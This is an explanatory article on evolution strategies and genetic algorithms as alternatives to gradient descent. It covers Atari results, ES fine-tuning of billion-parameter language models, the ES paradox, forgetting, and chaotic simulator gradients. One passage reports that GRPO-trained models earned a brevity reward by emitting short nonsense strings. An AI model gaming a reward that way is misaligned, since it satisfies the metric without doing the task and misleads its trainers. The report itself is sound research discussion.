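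The robot controllers were tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. To match TRPO, another gradient-based method, evolution strategies needed between 0.3 times as much experience (for a swimming robot) and 7.9 times as much (for a two-legged walker).

ES was also easy to spread over many computers. Every worker has the random seeds of all the others and can regenerate their perturbations, so it only has to send out its own score. By contrast, workers that compute a gradient together have to exchange the whole gradient. Increasing the number of processor cores from 18 to 1,440 cut the time a simulated humanoid took to learn to walk from 11 hours to 10 minutes.

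Evolution strategies nearly failed on some Atari games because many perturbed networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, which left little difference between their scores to learn from. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using a fixed set of example inputs and makes the network more sensitive to small changes in the image.

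They also tried two sizes of network on Atari, and the larger did slightly better on average. They argued that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. For example, giving a linear model a second copy of every input doubles its parameters without making the problem harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once we halve the noise and the learning rate.

### A genetic algorithm with four million parameters

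Such and colleagues tested their bare genetic algorithm (GA) on 13 Atari games later that year. Their network had more than 4 million parameters, which they believed was the largest anyone had evolved with a simple GA. Each generation had 1,000 members, and a run of a billion frames lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations.

The GA beat each of ES, A3C and DQN (an older reinforcement-learning method) on six of the 13 games. With six times as many frames, it beat ES on eight games and A3C and DQN on seven each. The comparison isn't quite even, because the published DQN results used only 200 million frames and the A3C scores came from different starting positions. Such and colleagues called the comparisons preliminary.

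As a control, they also guessed weights at random and kept the best network. The GA always beat random guessing, but random guessing beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. On Skiing and Venture, the GA's first generation outperformed the final DQN network. Some of these games evidently have good strategies that are easy to find by chance, or rewards that mislead other methods. Playing them well is therefore weak evidence that a GA can adjust 4 million parameters in any detail.

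The way they stored their networks supports the same conclusion. A network evolved by this GA is fully determined by the seed for its starting weights and one seed for each mutation in its ancestry. These seeds fit into a few thousand bytes, most of which are random. Selection picks each parent from at most 1,000 candidates, which provides about 10 bits of information per generation. Even the longest run could therefore put only about 18,000 bits about the game into the weights.

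### Evolution strategies against exact gradients

In 2017 Zhang, Clune and Stanley measured how closely ES follows the gradient as its population grows. They used the MNIST handwritten digits because backpropagation can compute an exact gradient there for comparison, which isn't possible on Atari. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, ES with a large enough population performed nearly as well as SGD on a network of about 3 million parameters.

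Qiu and colleagues put the populations in this early work at 10,000 or more, though they include Salimans's experiments, for which Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. For 10,000 perturbations and 3 million parameters, the formula from the section on dimension predicts a cosine of about 0.06 between the ES update and the gradient. Each update would also take over 3,000 times as much computation as a gradient if every offspring sees the same batch of images. So ES can imitate SGD on a network of this size, but it takes so much computation that nobody would use it when the gradient is available.

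The number of parameters trained with these methods grew little over the next few years. Qiu and colleagues list a 2025 ES result with about 2.5 million parameters. They also cite a 2024 GA that fine-tuned 9.5 million parameters of a Transformer but did worse than Adam, the standard gradient-based optimiser. Some groups used CMA-ES, a variant that learns which parameters to vary together, but it needs a table with d² entries for d parameters, and those who applied it to language models adjusted between 325 and 1,600 parameters.

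### Billions of parameters and a population of 30

Qiu and colleagues then applied plain ES to every parameter of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using only 30 offspring per step in their main experiments. They left out the refinements that Salimans had used, such as replacing rewards with their ranks and testing each perturbation together with its mirror image.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an equation that equals a target. For instance, 49, 41 and 73 can be combined to make 17 with 49 − (73 − 41). The model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward at the end for the right format and answer.

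The opponents were PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement-learning methods for language models, and Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO. All three sample answers, score them, and use backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test puzzles. Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO in three versions, and the table shows the best of them for each model:

| Model | Before | PPO | Best GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
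|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
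| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

Every method evaluated the same total number of answers. ES tried 15,000 perturbations over 500 steps, fewer than one for every 500,000 parameters of the largest model in the table. In a round bowl with 8 billion dimensions, those 500 steps together would make about two millionths of the progress of a single gradient step. The result therefore rules out the round bowl as a description of fine-tuning.

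The comparison doesn't show that ES beats gradient descent in general, because all the methods ES was compared with had to learn from the same scores, given at the end of an answer. In pretraining, by contrast, the model predicts the next token of a known text, and backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the loss on each batch.

A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ES on competition mathematics performed about as well as published models trained by reinforcement learning. ES also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%. Qiu and colleagues gave no reinforcement-learning results for ARC-AGI or Sudoku.

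### How firm the lead over reinforcement learning is

The size of ES's lead depends heavily on the implementation it is compared with. GRPO got the smallest Qwen model to only 0.5% with one software library but to 13.0% with another. ES had the convenience of using the same settings for every model. Qiu and colleagues tuned the weaker implementations over a grid of four settings per model but ran the stronger ones with a fixed standard configuration, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

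*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), by another group, reports nearly the same accuracy for ES and GRPO on Countdown, 37.4% and 37.8%, though ES ran for only 100 steps and might have improved further. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Qiu's team had measured 51.6% for ES and 42.5% for the best GRPO version.

That study then trained the same models on other tasks, one after another. The ES model's Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 29.3% after two more tasks and to 20.3% after a third, while the GRPO model was still at 40.4% after two. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness and adds that Qiu's team had not properly examined how models degrade when training continues.

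Qiu's team had some evidence to the contrary. They rewarded a model for short answers, using two training questions. Models trained with GRPO sometimes earned the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. ES needed no such penalty, and its models stayed closer to the original. But the team measured that closeness on eight simple questions, such as the capital of France, and a model can answer those much as before while losing a recently learned skill.

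The largest models so far are in *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, August 2026), a study by some of the same researchers. It used ES on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and looked at what happens when a model may try each problem several times. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each one on every try. With one try, the first model does better, solving 60% against an average of 50%. With two tries, the first still solves 60%, but the second solves 75% on average.

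Reinforcement learning tends to produce models of the first kind. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it usually had a small advantage over ES on the first try. The two were typically level at two tries, and ES was ahead with more. With enough tries, the original Qwen2.5 models also overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but they never overtook those trained with ES. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, Hayes and colleagues compared ES with reinforcement-learning models that others had released, so the training budgets may differ.

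### How EGGROLL makes large populations affordable

A population of 30 is small partly because ordinary ES runs inefficiently on graphics chips (GPUs). Each offspring has its own version of every weight. If an offspring processes one token at a time, the GPU fetches each weight from memory for a single multiplication, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Qiu's team got around this by having each offspring answer hundreds of questions.

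Sarkar and colleagues restructured the noise instead, in a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it treats each weight matrix W as follows:

1. For each offspring, draw two short lists of random numbers: a, with one number per output of the layer, and b, with one per input.
2. Let the perturbation of the weight from input j to output i be aᵢ × bⱼ, multiplied by the noise size σ.
3. Multiply the inputs of all the offspring by the shared matrix W in one large operation. Then add each offspring's own correction, which is σ × (b · u) × a for an input u.
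4. Score the offspring and share the scores.
5. Regenerate the lists from their random seeds, and move W by the score-weighted average of the perturbations.

The saving comes from the third step. For example, with a = (1, −1), b = (2, 1), u = (3, 4) and σ omitted, the full perturbation matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and multiplying it by u gives 10 and −10. EGGROLL gets the same result without forming the matrix, by computing b · u = 10 and then multiplying a by 10. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it draws 8,192 random numbers per offspring instead of 16.8 million.

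These perturbations have low rank, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Averaging thousands of them removes this restriction, so the update can change the matrix in any way. Sarkar and colleagues found that EGGROLL trains billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES when the population is large. It runs at up to 91% of the speed the chip reaches when only generating text.

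Researchers used EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. With one GPU and equal time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, and GRPO only 64. The recurrent design helped because it needs a fixed amount of memory per answer, which leaves room for more offspring. On Qwen Transformers, the two methods performed about equally. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and training it for 12 hours on 32 GPUs raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from 13% to 30%.

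### When the update approaches the gradient

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that as the number of parameters d grows, the average ES update approaches the true gradient if the noise σ in each parameter shrinks faster than 1/√d. ES climbs the reward averaged over random perturbations of the parameters. These perturbations have a length of about σ√d, so in high dimensions the averaging can blur the reward severely.

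A simple function shows why that rate matters. Let

f(x) = x₁ + x₁ × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

At the origin, the slope along x₁ is exactly 1 and all the others are 0. The average ES update gives a slope of 1 + σ²(d + 2) along x₁ instead. With σ = 0.1/√d that is about 1.01, which is close to the true value. With σ = 1/√d it is about 2, however large d is, and with σ = 10/√d it is about 101.

The theorem holds even if the reward has jumps, provided the reward is smooth close to the parent, doesn't grow too quickly far away, and has a gradient whose length stays bounded as d grows. Under stricter smoothness conditions, the theorem also holds for the simplest EGGROLL perturbations.

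These results describe the average over infinitely many perturbations. The theorem removes a systematic error but doesn't establish how many offspring are needed to average out the random error. With a million offspring and 7 billion parameters, the formula from the section on dimension gives a cosine of only 0.012.

### Pretraining from random weights

EGGROLL's large populations allowed Sarkar and colleagues to attempt pretraining. They built EGG, a recurrent network with six layers of width 256, whose weights are all 8-bit integers. It has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that don't fit into 8 bits. This makes it awkward to train with backpropagation but not with ES. EGG learned to predict text one character at a time, using 16 sequences per training step.

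A population of 2 did far worse than larger populations on the same data. The largest population, with 1,048,576 members on a single GPU, reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer with the same depth and width trained by backpropagation and SGD with the same batch size.

That result is remarkable for a method that uses only scores, but the comparison is weak evidence that ES can compete at pretraining. EGG and the Transformer have different architectures, which may account for some of the difference in results. Engineers also rarely train Transformers with plain SGD, because Adam usually works much better. A fair test would include a Transformer trained with Adam and, if possible, a version of EGG trained with gradients.

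The largest ES run also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. With that amount of computation, backpropagation could have trained a larger network on much more text. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way of using more computation when data are scarce, which is fair.

Both losses are also high. A loss of 3.40 bits is equivalent to choosing among 10.6 equally likely next characters, and 3.58 bits to choosing among 12. Neither network is close to a useful language model, and methods that perform about equally well at this stage may not do so as the loss falls. No larger pretraining run by ES seems to have appeared by October 2026, though it is hard to be sure.

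EGG is also small enough for its population to cover a good part of the parameter space. By the usual estimate of 12 × layers × width², the Transformer has about 4.7 million weights. If EGG has about as many, the round-bowl formula gives these cosines between the ES update and the gradient:

| Experiment | Parameters | Population | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Clune and Stanley, digits from random weights | 3 million | 10,000 | 0.06 |
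| Sarkar and colleagues, text from random weights | About 4.7 million | 1,048,576 | 0.43 |
| Qiu and colleagues, fine-tuning on Countdown | 8 billion | 30 | 0.00006 |

The two experiments that started from random weights trained networks less than a thousandth the size of the fine-tuned model, but with populations about 330 and 35,000 times as large. Fine-tuning succeeded even though its update should have been almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, presumably because only a few directions in weight space have much effect on a pretrained model's performance.

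## Why thirty random perturbations can fine-tune billions of parameters

In the worst case, a search that uses only scores needs work proportional to the number of parameters d, yet Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 offspring per step. Fine-tuning must therefore be much easier than the worst case. This result doesn't explain what makes it easier, or show whether the movement at right angles to the gradient does damage that the training score doesn't measure.

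### A small signal in a large step

Dailey and colleagues split each ES update into a signal, which points along the gradient, and noise at right angles to it. If the reward near the parent is almost a tilted plane, the geometry from the section on dimension applies. The signal has length α, the step size, however many offspring there are, and the noise has length

α × √((d − 1) / N)

With 7 billion parameters and N = 30, the noise is about 15,000 times as long as the signal.

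On a tilted plane this noise would be harmless, because moving sideways changes nothing. Real rewards bend downwards, so sideways movement has a cost. Leaving out smaller terms, the average gain from one update is

α × ρ × ‖g‖ − α² × tr(Q) / 2N

Here ‖g‖ is the steepness of the reward and tr(Q) is the sum of its downward curvatures in all d directions. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the offspring's rewards follow the slope. ES makes progress as long as the second term, the curvature penalty, is smaller than the first.

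The number of parameters matters here only through tr(Q), and the population size only through the penalty, so adding offspring should stop helping once the penalty is small. Dailey and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning 4 × 4 Sudoku by measuring how much updates from populations of different sizes improved the model. The average improvement levelled off at around 30 offspring, although larger populations kept reducing the length of the noise.

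### The parent improves while every offspring fails

More surprisingly, they found that the parent can keep improving when all of its offspring are worse than it is, which they call the ES paradox. At the start of fine-tuning, a good share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through, that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving. This happened with Qwen on Sudoku and Countdown, and with another 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, on Sudoku.

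Offspring lie much further from the parent than the parent moves in one update. With the settings in these runs (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), each offspring is about 84 units away in parameter space, while an update is about 7.6 units long. Curvature lowers performance in proportion to the square of the distance, so it lowers an offspring's performance about 120 times as much as the updated parent's.

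Suppose the average offspring scores 12 points below the parent, the offspring's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the slope accounts for half of their variance. All 30 offspring then almost certainly score below the parent. By the formula, the update loses 0.1 points to curvature and gains 0.25 from the slope, so the parent improves by 0.15.

The offspring's scores remain comparable because random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost exactly the same length. Distance from the parent therefore lowers each score by a similar amount, and the remaining differences still give some information about direction. Dailey and colleagues checked this by scoring the same 300 directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well far from the parent also tended to do relatively well close to it.

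Smaller perturbations did produce offspring that beat the parent, but training made much less progress with them. The reward is jagged over very short distances, which hides the slope unless the perturbations are fairly large.

They also tried following only the best of the 30 perturbations, shrunk to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. The signal-and-noise model predicts this, because the best of 30 random draws lies about two standard deviations above the mean and, at the same length, carries only about 37% of the weighted average's signal.

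### Why moving sideways costs so little

All this depends on tr(Q) being small. If all 7 billion directions curved as sharply as the sharpest few, the penalty would overwhelm the signal. Several kinds of indirect evidence suggest that most directions in a pretrained model are nearly flat.

The oldest explanation comes from work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable quantities needed to learn a task. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) examines why ordinary gradient descent can tune hundreds of millions of parameters on only hundreds or thousands of examples. It found that adjusting a small number of parameter combinations could work as well as adjusting every parameter. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models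 had lower intrinsic dimensions.

A low intrinsic dimension shows that a few directions are enough to find a solution. ES moves along all directions at once, so it also needs the rest to be harmless. Liang and colleagues proposed that they are. In their view, a small set of sharply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement, and this set doesn't grow in proportion to the model.

Part of Liang and colleagues' evidence is a pattern in training. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 100 school mathematics problems, its reward rose, peaked and then fell with both ES and GRPO. A simple model with 16 sharply curved directions and 112 gently curved ones produces the same pattern. The parent quickly climbs along the sharp directions, while noise slowly builds up along the gentle ones until it reduces the reward by more than the climb still adds. Other training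 problems could also make the reward fall, and the researchers did not measure the curvature itself.

The researchers also tested random perturbations on three tasks with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and found that small populations still included helpful ones at every model size. Cognizant, whose AI lab took part in the work, puts the necessary population at about 30 to 40 in its summary, *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026).

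The ES paradox implies a minimum number of curved directions. Dailey and colleagues use a measure called effective rank, which is the square of the sum of the curvatures divided by the sum of their squares. If 200 directions are equally curved and billions are flat, the effective rank is 200. In their model, a population whose average lies five standard deviations below the parent implies an effective rank of at least 50. The number of important directions may therefore be tiny compared with 7 billion, but it is more than two or three.

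### Good models close to the pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured what share of the perturbed models beat the original by a given margin. The share rose steadily with model size, so even a small population is more likely to include a helpful perturbation when the model is larger. The chance that 30 offspring include at least one is 26% if one perturbation in a hundred helps, and 96% if one in ten does.

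Gan and Isola built RandOpt, a method with no training steps. It tries thousands of random perturbations of the pretrained model, keeps the best 50, and combines their answers by vote. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation. However, it has to run all 50 models to answer each question, and part of its gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning, as was also true of some of the rival methods.

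RandOpt's result is compatible with the ES paradox because the two mostly describe different stages of fine-tuning. RandOpt depends on finding perturbations that beat the original model, and these are common around the pretrained weights, where fine-tuning begins. After a few hundred steps, better models are too rare for a population of 30 to include any. ES can do without them because it combines the scores of bad offspring, and only a method that does this keeps improving.

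A perturbation that improved a model's mathematics often made it worse at chemistry or writing, and this specialisation increased with model size.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2023 with MeZO, a method that can work with a single pair of mirror-image perturbations per step, so the size of the model does not make 30 the minimum. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute most of the difference in the number needed to the reward. MeZO succeeded with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer and changes with almost any change in the weights. Many ES experiments only count right answers, so the two members of a pair often get the same score, which gives no information about how to change the weights.

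But ties were too rare to explain why very small populations failed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 questions per step, 19% of pairs tied, so with two pairs, both would tie in fewer than 4% of steps. Cho and Han found a bigger problem in the z-scores. With only two pairs, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, whether the pairs differ by one question or by ten. The update is therefore full-sized even when the difference between the pairs carries almost no information.

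They compared z-scores with raw reward differences, using two pairs per step, on three sizes of Qwen model and two tasks. With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero in all six cases. With raw differences, it improved in five and held steady in the sixth, the smallest model on school mathematics. This fits the penalty formula. At the same step size, cutting the population from 30 to 2 makes the penalty 15 times as large, and raw differences compensate by shrinking the step when the rewards differ little.

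### Where the noise goes

Noise that costs nothing on the training task still moves the weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* treats this movement as a random walk. After T steps, the squared distance from the original model should be about

α² × T × d / N

The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each. Putting its settings into the formula gives these distances:

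| Tasks completed | Predicted for ES | Measured for ES | Measured for GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

The prediction assumes that the rewards don't affect how far the model moves, and it is almost exactly right. ES moved the model about a hundred times as far as GRPO to reach similar accuracy. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, while ES changed nearly all of them. But models on the straight line between the two solutions also performed well, so most of the extra distance had little effect on the tasks.

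On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ES model's score fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model's rose to 78.3%. Accuracy on the first task, Countdown, fell from 74.5% to 64.9% on average after three more tasks with ES, but stayed at about 70% with GRPO. However, the ES model got 2.2 points better at following instructions, while the GRPO model got 1.3 points worse.

So a direction can be flat for one task and matter for another, as Gan and Isola's specialists also suggest. Even when a fine-tuning task has a low effective dimension, changing the rest of the model can harm other tasks. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* also attributes the forgetting in models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to large changes spread across nearly all the weights.

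With 300 training steps per task instead of 100, ES did better on each task alone, but the model lost much more of what it had learned before. A larger population would reduce the drift, but even with ten times as many offspring, the model would still move about a third as far.

In *HYPER-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call direct ES "highly ineffective" for models with billions of parameters. They prove that as the number of parameters d grows, even the best-aligned member of a limited population is almost perpendicular to the gradient. This is correct, but Dailey and colleagues start from the same fact and show that ES can still make progress if moving perpendicular to the gradient does little harm.

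Their main experiments don't settle the matter either. They did not test plain ES on all the weights. Instead, they applied CMA-ES to small low-rank corrections (known as LoRA) in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. These are average accuracies on four arithmetic tests:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES on the corrections | 52.8% | 72.0% |
| GRPO on the corrections | 56.2% | 73.5% |
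| Hyper-ES | 57.1% | 74.3% |

Hyper-ES begins with ten short GRPO runs of seven steps each. CMA-ES then searches for a way to combine the ten resulting changes in each layer, a search over 960 numbers for the smaller model. When Gu and colleagues replaced the ten changes with random directions, accuracy fell to 47.6%. An evolution strategy can easily search over 960 numbers, but here the search was only useful when the directions came from gradients.

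### What pretraining has already supplied

Ordinary ES fine-tuning starts with a model that gradient descent has already trained. Gan and Isola illustrated the role of this earlier training with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They trained one copy on many kinds of curve, trained another only on straight lines, and left a third untrained. Then they perturbed each copy 1,000 times and looked for versions that continued a particular straight line well.

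Perturbing the untrained network hardly changed its predictions, and no good solution was nearby. Perturbing the network trained on many curves produced a wide range of continuations, some of which fitted well. The network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, so perturbations could improve it little. Perturbations therefore found better solutions only after gradient descent had taught the network a variety of skills.

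Pretraining also makes the scores informative. Suppose a model without pretraining gets one puzzle in a million right by luck. If 30 offspring each try 200 puzzles, there is less than a 1% chance that any of them gets even one right. In nearly every step, all the scores are zero, so ES has no basis for updating the parameters. A smoother measure, such as the error in predicting text, avoids this problem, and Sarkar and colleagues used one when they trained a small language model from random weights.

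ES doesn't strictly need a pretrained network. Dailey and colleagues also trained an image network with 60,000 parameters from random weights, using only 16 offspring per step, and found the same paradox. But that network is more than 100,000 times smaller than their language models, so the result doesn't show that a large untrained model has enough flat directions for a small population.

In Dailey and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the scores carried little information compared with the size of the model. Each run produced 15,000 scores, from 30 offspring at each of 500 steps. If each score is a count of correct answers out of 800, it holds less than 10 bits, so a run's scores hold at most about 18 kilobytes. The model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and it had already learned to read a puzzle, do arithmetic and write out an answer through pretraining with gradients.

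## Where gradient methods break down

Pretraining suits gradient methods unusually well because the loss is smooth, every layer of the network is differentiable, and each token of text provides some training signal. Without these conditions, even an exact gradient can be useless. A search that uses only scores may then do better, but it can also fail.

### Slopes that explode over many steps

Take a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), and apply it repeatedly. The slope of one step is 4 − 8x. By the chain rule, the slope of the final value with respect to the starting value is the product of the slopes of all the steps. Starting from 0.3:

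| Step | x before the step | Slope of this step | Slope of the whole run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.840 | −2.72 | −4.35 |
| 3 | 0.538 | −0.30 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.994 | −3.95 | −5.18 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 3.82 | −19.8 |

On average the product roughly doubles with each step, and after 20 steps it is about −536,000. This slope is correct, but it only predicts the effect of changes much smaller than a millionth. The graph of the final value has 524,288 peaks between 0 and 1, so a change of any ordinary size moves to an unrelated part of it. Systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially like this are called chaotic.

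With 2.5 in place of 4, x settles at 0.6, where each step has a slope of −0.5. The product then halves in size at every step, so the starting value soon hardly affects the result.

In a system with many variables, each step has a matrix of slopes, called its Jacobian, and backpropagation multiplies these matrices together. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a criterion based on the Jacobian's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. Gradients tend to grow exponentially with the number of steps if the largest eigenvalue is typically above 1 in size, and they shrink if all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size.

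They tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With one set of random starting weights, many eigenvalues were above 1 and the gradient exploded. When they multiplied the same weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. Backpropagation through 400 steps of the simulation never produced a useful way to walk, despite an extensive search over settings. PPO, which doesn't differentiate the simulator, easily did better.

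Neural networks are typically designed to avoid chaos because backpropagation doesn't work in it, as *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) notes. Anyone building a language model can choose a stable architecture, but a robot simulator has to follow the physics even when it is chaotic. Networks that imitate chaotic systems have the same difficulty. *Data-driven Random-feature Approximation of Koopman Generators of Nonlinear Continuous-time Systems* (2026) reports exponentially growing gradients in a network trained on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos.

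A long chain of training steps doesn't have to amplify small changes to the parameters. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) computed the Jacobian of an entire training run for a network with 4,810 parameters. About 3,000 of its singular values, which measure how much training stretches small changes to the initial parameters, were extremely close to 1.

### When scores estimate the slope better

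Metz and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a bowl covered in ripples:

0.1 × sin(kx) + (x/10)² + 0.1

Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to x and want the slope of the average loss. For large k the ripples average out, leaving the slope of the bowl, which is 0.1 at x = 5. We can estimate this slope by averaging the exact gradients at randomly perturbed points, or by using only the losses at those points, as an evolution strategy (ES) does.

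With k = 100, a single exact gradient has a standard deviation of about 7.1 because it mostly measures the ripples. A single estimate computed from the losses, with the average loss subtracted, has a standard deviation of about 0.27. Exact gradients therefore need more than 600 times as many samples for the same accuracy. When the ripples are gentle, exact gradients are the better choice.

This example has only one dimension, and estimates from scores get worse as dimensions are added. But Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, proved that when the cost function is bounded, the variance of these estimates has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how steep the simulator's slopes are. In a chaotic system, the exact gradient's variance can grow exponentially, so over enough steps it becomes the worse estimate, as they observed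 with a double pendulum. Stiffness had a similar effect when one block pushed another. Exact gradients worked better than scores with a soft contact spring, but worse with a spring 100 times as stiff.

The survey *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds substantial evidence that zeroth-order methods can outperform correctly computed simulator gradients, though not on all problems.

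### Smoothing and its price

The simplest remedy for exploding gradients is to backpropagate through only the last few steps. The simulated robot Ant learned to walk this way, but only when the number of steps was within a narrow range. The shortened gradient is biased because it omits effects that take longer to appear.

ES instead follows the slope of a blurred loss. This works if the blurring removes the ripples and leaves the bowl. It can't help much with the repeated rule above, because the average final value after 20 steps is about one half, almost regardless of the starting value.

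ES also has to run the whole sequence for every offspring before each update. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, found a way to update more often:

1. Start N copies of the system, each with a running total of perturbations set to zero.
2. Run every copy for K steps with a fresh perturbation of the parameters, and add that perturbation to the copy's total.
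3. Multiply each copy's loss over those steps by its total, average the results and divide by σ² to estimate the gradient.
4. Update the parameters, then continue each copy from where it stopped.

The running total matters because earlier perturbations still affect a copy's current state, but ordinary ES on short stretches attributes the whole result to the latest perturbation. When Vicol and colleagues tuned the learning rate for 5,000 steps of training on handwritten digits, ordinary ES on short stretches settled on poor values, while the persistent version found good ones. The persistent version could also optimise accuracy directly, even though accuracy has no useful gradient.

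For a sequence of 5,000 steps, with 1,000 copies and stretches of 10 steps, one update costs roughly this much:

| Method | Work, in forward steps | System states in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full backpropagation | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| ES on the full sequence | 5 million | 1,000 |
| Persistent ES | 10,000 | 1,000, plus the running totals |

However, each persistent update uses only a short stretch, and its variance still grows with the number of parameters. The copies' states also depend partly on older parameter values, which introduces error unless the learning rate is small.

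### Scores with jumps

Suppose a throw scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 otherwise, and it clears the wall whenever θ plus bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 is at least 0. The chance of success is 16% at θ = −1 and 31% at θ = −0.5, so raising θ helps. But the slope of each throw's score is zero, because a tiny change in θ almost never changes the result. A million exact gradients therefore have an average of zero and a variance of zero, so nothing in them shows that the average is wrong. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging gives the right slope, which is 0.24 at θ = −1.

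Many simulators replace such jumps with steep ramps. If the ramp is 0.001 wide and θ = 0, its slope is 1,000, but only about one throw in 2,500 lands on it. A batch of 100 throws misses the ramp 96% of the time and gives an estimated slope of zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10, while the correct slope is 0.4. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because the estimate is correct on average but nearly every batch gives a wrong answer that looks precise.

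Methods that combine both estimates and give more weight to the one with less variance can also fail near a jump, where the exact gradient can seem to have no variance and receive all the weight. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, confirmed this failure in tasks built around collisions and friction, and fixed it by switching to scores when a statistical test suggested a jump.

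On standard robot tasks, however, they found high variance was the bigger problem. They made the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper, a one-legged robot. For Hopper, using only scores worked better than using only exact gradients. Combining the two, with separate weights at every time step, gave the best results on both robots.

### Between the two camps

A language model's answer is a series of discrete tokens, and a program that checks the answer may only return right or wrong. Backpropagation can't pass through either the choice of tokens or the checker. But the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens do have slopes. Policy-gradient methods use these slopes through the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE:

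gradient of the average reward = average of R(y) × ∇ log p(y)

Here y is an answer, R(y) is its reward, and p(y) is the probability that the model gives it. The average reward is the sum of p(y) × R(y) over all answers. Only p(y) depends on the weights, so the formula doesn't include the slope of the reward.

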